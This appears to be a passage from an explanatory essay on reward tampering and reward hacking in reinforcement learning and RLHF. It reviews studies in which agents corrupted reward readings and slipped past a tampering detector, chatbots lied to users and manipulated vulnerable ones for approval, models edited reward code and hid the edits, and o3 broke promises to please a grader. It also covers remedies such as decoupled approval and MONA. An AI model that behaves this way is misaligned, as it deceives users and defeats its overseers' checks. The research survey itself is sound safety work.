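In RLHF, the reward model acts as an evidence rule, but it is separate from the language model it trains. The language model need not contain a copy of it, and nothing in the procedure makes the language model work out which response would score highest. Shah traced rigging to designs that combine a clever controller with a separate estimator of the reward, as RLHF does. The language model also writes the responses that people compare, so its behaviour affects what the reward model learns. By Armstrong and colleagues' definition, such a process is generally riggable.

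Their theorems, however, apply to agents that choose actions to maximize expected reward. Some recent theory still assumes that trained systems do this. For example, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models the system as picking the policy with the highest learned reward, given what it knows about the world.

### Does reward become the goal?

In the simplest training methods, reward enters only as a multiplier. If w stands for the numbers inside the network, each step of training changes them by

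α × reward × ∇ log π(action | situation)

where α is a small step size and the last term is the direction that makes the action just taken more likely. A high reward strengthens whatever produced the action. The formula doesn't hand the network a reward to want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite Alex Turner's point from 2022 that a model can reliably earn high reward without reasoning about reward or having any internal concept of it. In one well-known case, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin simply learned to run to the right.

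The reply is that, by the same formula, if a model works out what its grader wants and acts on that, a high reward strengthens this reasoning too. This strategy earns reward in almost every task, unlike running to the right, which works only in some games. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect models to become more likely to discover it as developers scale up reinforcement learning. Training can't easily remove the strategy either, because as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that pursues the grader's approval earns the same reward as one that does what its developers intend.

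So we can't infer a model's goals from its reward function, but we also can't assume that reward isn't one of them. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, suggest a way to talk about incentives without knowing the model's goals, by asking which behaviour the training updates make more likely. In this sense, the simple Q-learning agent that avoided asking its parents had an incentive to avoid them, although it didn't plan.

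A trained system might tamper with its feedback out of habit, because tampering earned reward in the past, or because it predicts that tampering will earn reward now. If the system came to believe that tampering no longer earns reward, it would keep tampering in the first case but stop in the second.

### An agent that could move its own reward

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated three-dimensional world that DeepMind researchers built to test whether agents manipulate their feedback. The world has no protected reward channel. It stores the reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or carry like any other object. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other also corrupts every later reading. The agent's task is to collect small apples worth 1 each and then open a door to a large apple worth 10.

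Uesato and colleagues trained a standard reinforcement learner in this world. It tampered in 78 per cent of episodes, mostly ignored the apples, and averaged a true score of 1.0. An agent trained with a protected reward averaged 14.8 and disturbed the blocks in 6 per cent of episodes, presumably by accident. When the experimenters added a penalty each time a trained detector flagged tampering, the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and its tampering rate was 84 per cent. *Corrigibility* had warned that penalties would have this effect.

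This is wireheading by a trained neural network, but planning isn't needed to explain it. Moving a block changed the reading by far more than an apple did, so training made the agent more likely to move blocks. The form of feedback also mattered. According to Kumar and colleagues, an agent that learned by imitating demonstrations left the blocks alone, although it too could have corrupted its feedback.

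### Training on users' approval

People are easier to influence than a well-guarded reward channel. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a chatbot learns from its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round it talked to users simulated by other language models, and training then made the approved responses more likely. Harmful behaviour increased within a few rounds in all four kinds of conversation they tried, and these correspond to different theoretical cases:

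- When users asked for help with a booking, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this. The model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. This is input tampering, because the people supplying the reward were judging a false picture of the world.
- Some users were wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the risks, so that more of them would try it. This is feedback tampering, and it resembles the drug that makes people easy to satisfy. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic.
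- In political and therapy-like conversations, users already wanted agreement or encouragement, and the model learned to supply it. This is plain gaming of a bad measure, since the model didn't have to change anyone to get its reward.

Most real users would presumably not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use. Williams and colleagues therefore ran the therapy conversations again with only 2 per cent of users rewarding such encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from their background descriptions, encouraged drug use only with them, and gave the others sound advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

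Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to reason in a private scratchpad before it answered. It almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes after misreading the user's situation. In some cases it argued openly for manipulating users for their own good. The researchers caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer. The order of events suggests that the model was manipulating users out of habit rather than planning to, because training had produced the behaviour without a scratchpad and the justifications appeared afterwards.

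The obvious remedies did not work reliably. Mixing in safety examples made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking conversations, this filtering stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of their trips instead.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, so we can infer little about deployed chatbots from the rates. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained with RLHF learned to mislead real human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

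### Writing the evidence

A model can also affect what a reward model learns without influencing any person. Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, so that its good responses to certain prompts often contained the word "AI" and its poor ones didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. It did not favour the word itself, and when two responses were otherwise similar, it ranked the one without "AI" higher 79 per cent of the time.

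A comparison records which response won, but not why. In 41 per cent of the pairs, only the winner contained "AI", and in 0.12 per cent only the loser did. Human judges produced a similar imbalance. The reward model learned to favour the word, and reinforcement learning raised the proportion of responses containing it from 19 to 100 per cent. In further tests, picking the highest-scoring of several responses amplified brand promotion, sexism and talk of self-preservation in the same way.

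The jump to 100 per cent overstates the effect of the corrupted evidence. Hahm and colleagues also tried external reward models that did not favour the word "AI", and picking the responses these models scored highest still made the word more common. This language model's best responses contained the word, so any method that favoured good responses would also favour it.

To isolate the effect of the corrupted comparisons, Hahm and colleagues used them to train two ordinary models in which the word had no connection with quality. The share of responses containing the word rose from 10 to 21 per cent in one model and from 11 to 15 per cent in the other. So one model's behaviour can distort what other models learn, but the effect was much smaller.

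This is riggable learning, because the learned reward depends on the behavior of the system that supplies the evidence. The result isn't evidence that the model had an incentive to rig anything. The experimenters created the link between quality and "AI", and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. A model that could plan might use the same weakness to preserve a trait by doing its best work only when it displayed that trait, but the experiment doesn't test this.

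### When gaming spreads

Even an uncorrupted reward model has flaws that training can exploit. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three families of models against imperfect reward models and checked the results with better reward models. Between 41 and 66 per cent of the gain in reward did not reflect a real improvement in quality.

What the models learned depended on which behaviour each reward model scored too highly. One overrated confident detail, and models trained on it invented facts about non-existent things in 97 to 100 per cent of tests. Another overrated displays of diligence, and models trained on it deflected factual questions in 67 to 98 per cent of tests. All of this is only gaming, because the reward models did not change. We would expect such a close match between flaw and behaviour if reward had strengthened the models' habits.

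In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues found that a few language models went from gaming their reward to rewriting it after training in increasingly gameable environments, although nobody had trained them to edit reward code. The models tampered with their reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 per cent, and tried to hide it in seven of those, according to *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) by Ozer, Erenay and Berber.

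This is reward-function tampering. The models can't have been repeating a habit of editing reward code, since their training gave them no such habit. They might have generalized a habit of taking shortcuts, or reasoned their way to the edit. The seven attempts at concealment look more like planning, but seven cases are very few. As Hahm and colleagues note, the files that the models edited played no part in their actual training, so the edits brought them no reward. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* adds that the training sequence was artificial and may have no natural counterpart. It also reports that neither retraining the models against gaming nor training them to be harmless completely eliminated the tampering.

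In a 2025 Anthropic study, MacDiarmid and colleagues examined models that learned to exploit the scoring of coding tasks during reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) summarizes the results as showing that this exploitation could spread to much broader misbehaviour, including pretending to be aligned and acts resembling sabotage. Ozer and colleagues put the rate of attempted sabotage at 12 per cent in one test based on safety research.

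The exploits were ordinary reward gaming. The sabotage is harder to fit into the theory because the coding tasks didn't reward it. It seems to be a side effect of what the models learned about themselves or their situation while cheating. Some changes to training reduced it, including inoculation prompting, which narrows the gap between what developers ask for and what they reward. Højmark and colleagues describe this method as a partial remedy that can leave some undesirable behaviour.

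### Changing what a model believes about its grader

None of these studies changes a model's beliefs about reward while holding the rest of the situation fixed. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, set out to do this. They trained two copies of the same model, each on its own set of thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one set, the automated grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership wants the task finished at any cost. The documents describe what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants but never show a model acting on either, so the models can't copy an example.

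In the main test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish a coding task. Højmark and colleagues compared an early and a late stage in the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. The table shows how often each broke its promise:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
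|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model's behavior depended heavily on what it believed would earn reward. If it had only learned a habit of breaking promises to finish tasks, the two percentages in its row would be about the same. Its behavior also depended on this belief in a second test, where it could falsify a report.

Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the grader's supposed preferences gained influence over the model's choices relative to the preferences of users and OpenAI's leadership and the requirements of a fictional European law. The model's leanings changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

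This is the best evidence here that a trained system can act on an incentive, but the behavior is gaming rather than tampering. The late model did what it predicted the grader would reward, but it had no way in the test to alter the grader or the evidence used to build the grader.

The o3 results also call for caution because they come from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the models had not had the safety training that a released model gets. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the models' beliefs. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues tried it on models they had built to please a known party. It usually identified that party, but for the model built to please users, the results pointed slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations.

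They also tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. On one style choice, switching the grader's supposed preference shifted the original gpt-oss-120b's choices by an average of 33 percentage points and the cheating version's by 86. The shift was 2 points for the original Kimi K2.5 and 15 for its cheating version. The documents mentioned none of the cheats, so these models had apparently learned something more general about pleasing graders.

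Evidence from inside a newer model supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Fable 5, in which researchers found an internal representation of the grader. When they suppressed it, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. Turner argues that a model *need not* represent its reward process, but this model did represent it and used the representation.

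### Training methods that remove the incentive

Uesato and colleagues tried to change what the updates reinforce. A supervisor scores each action for its overall desirability, including its long-term effects, and the agent learns to maximize only the immediate score, so it has no reason to set up opportunities to tamper later. With this method, which uses approval without decoupling, the agent still tampered when it happened to pass close to the blocks.

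Decoupling deals with those cases. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, and training uses only the answer.

Suppose the delivery robot is equally likely to deliver a parcel, which its supervisor scores at 1, or to jog the rating screen, which the supervisor scores at 0. Jogging the screen adds 100 to whatever rating appears next. If the robot always gets feedback on what it has just done, delivering scores 1 and jogging scores 100. With decoupling, the robot jogs the screen half the time, whichever action it gets feedback on. The corruption therefore adds 50 to both averages instead of favouring jogging, so delivering scores 51 and jogging scores 50.

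The results in the world with the apples and blocks were:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Protected reward | 6% | 14.8 |

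The guarantee assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every answer. The guarantee would fail if an agent could persuade its supervisor to approve of screen-jogging in particular. The supervisor in these experiments was also a program, trained in advance with access to the true rewards.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea of short-sighted training with far-sighted approval to language models. In one experiment, which is close to a model grading itself, Gemini 1.5 Flash first writes test cases for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. It earns reward for correct tests, even if they don't cover the whole problem, and then for code that passes them. The model's first step therefore determines the standard for its second, as in the earlier example of the child choosing a parent.

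Suppose a model writes tests and then code to pass them. Easy and thorough tests both earn a reward of 0.9, and the code then earns 1 on easy tests or 0.6 on thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the rewards from both steps, so it favors easy tests, which total 1.9 rather than 1.5. MONA trains each step only on its own reward, so the model gets no extra reward for writing tests that make the coding step easier. In the experiment, ordinary training taught the model to write trivial tests and poor code. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. Both models tried writing trivial tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this. The model didn't need to plan ahead, because ordinary training credited the test-writing step with the reward from the coding step.

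MONA doesn't help when a single action is enough to manipulate the feedback. A model can still flatter a user in one reply, so MONA would not have prevented the therapy results of Williams and colleagues, where each conversation had only one exchange. The model also still has an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval. People can't approve of good plans that they don't understand, so MONA may reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems and developed it with much more capable ones in mind.

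To prevent the cheating, approval has to reflect whether a plan looks good before the model carries it out. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval on the results that a frozen copy of the model later achieved, the cheating came back.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested approval from a trained model in a small grid where an agent can tamper with its input by blocking a camera with one box, then score with two. In the original researchers' data, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5 per cent of episodes, while MONA with perfect approval led to no cheating and to the intended behaviour in 99.9 per cent. With learned approval, Heath's best agent never cheated either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath trained it for at most a few thousand steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may not have learned enough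 to cheat or to do the task.
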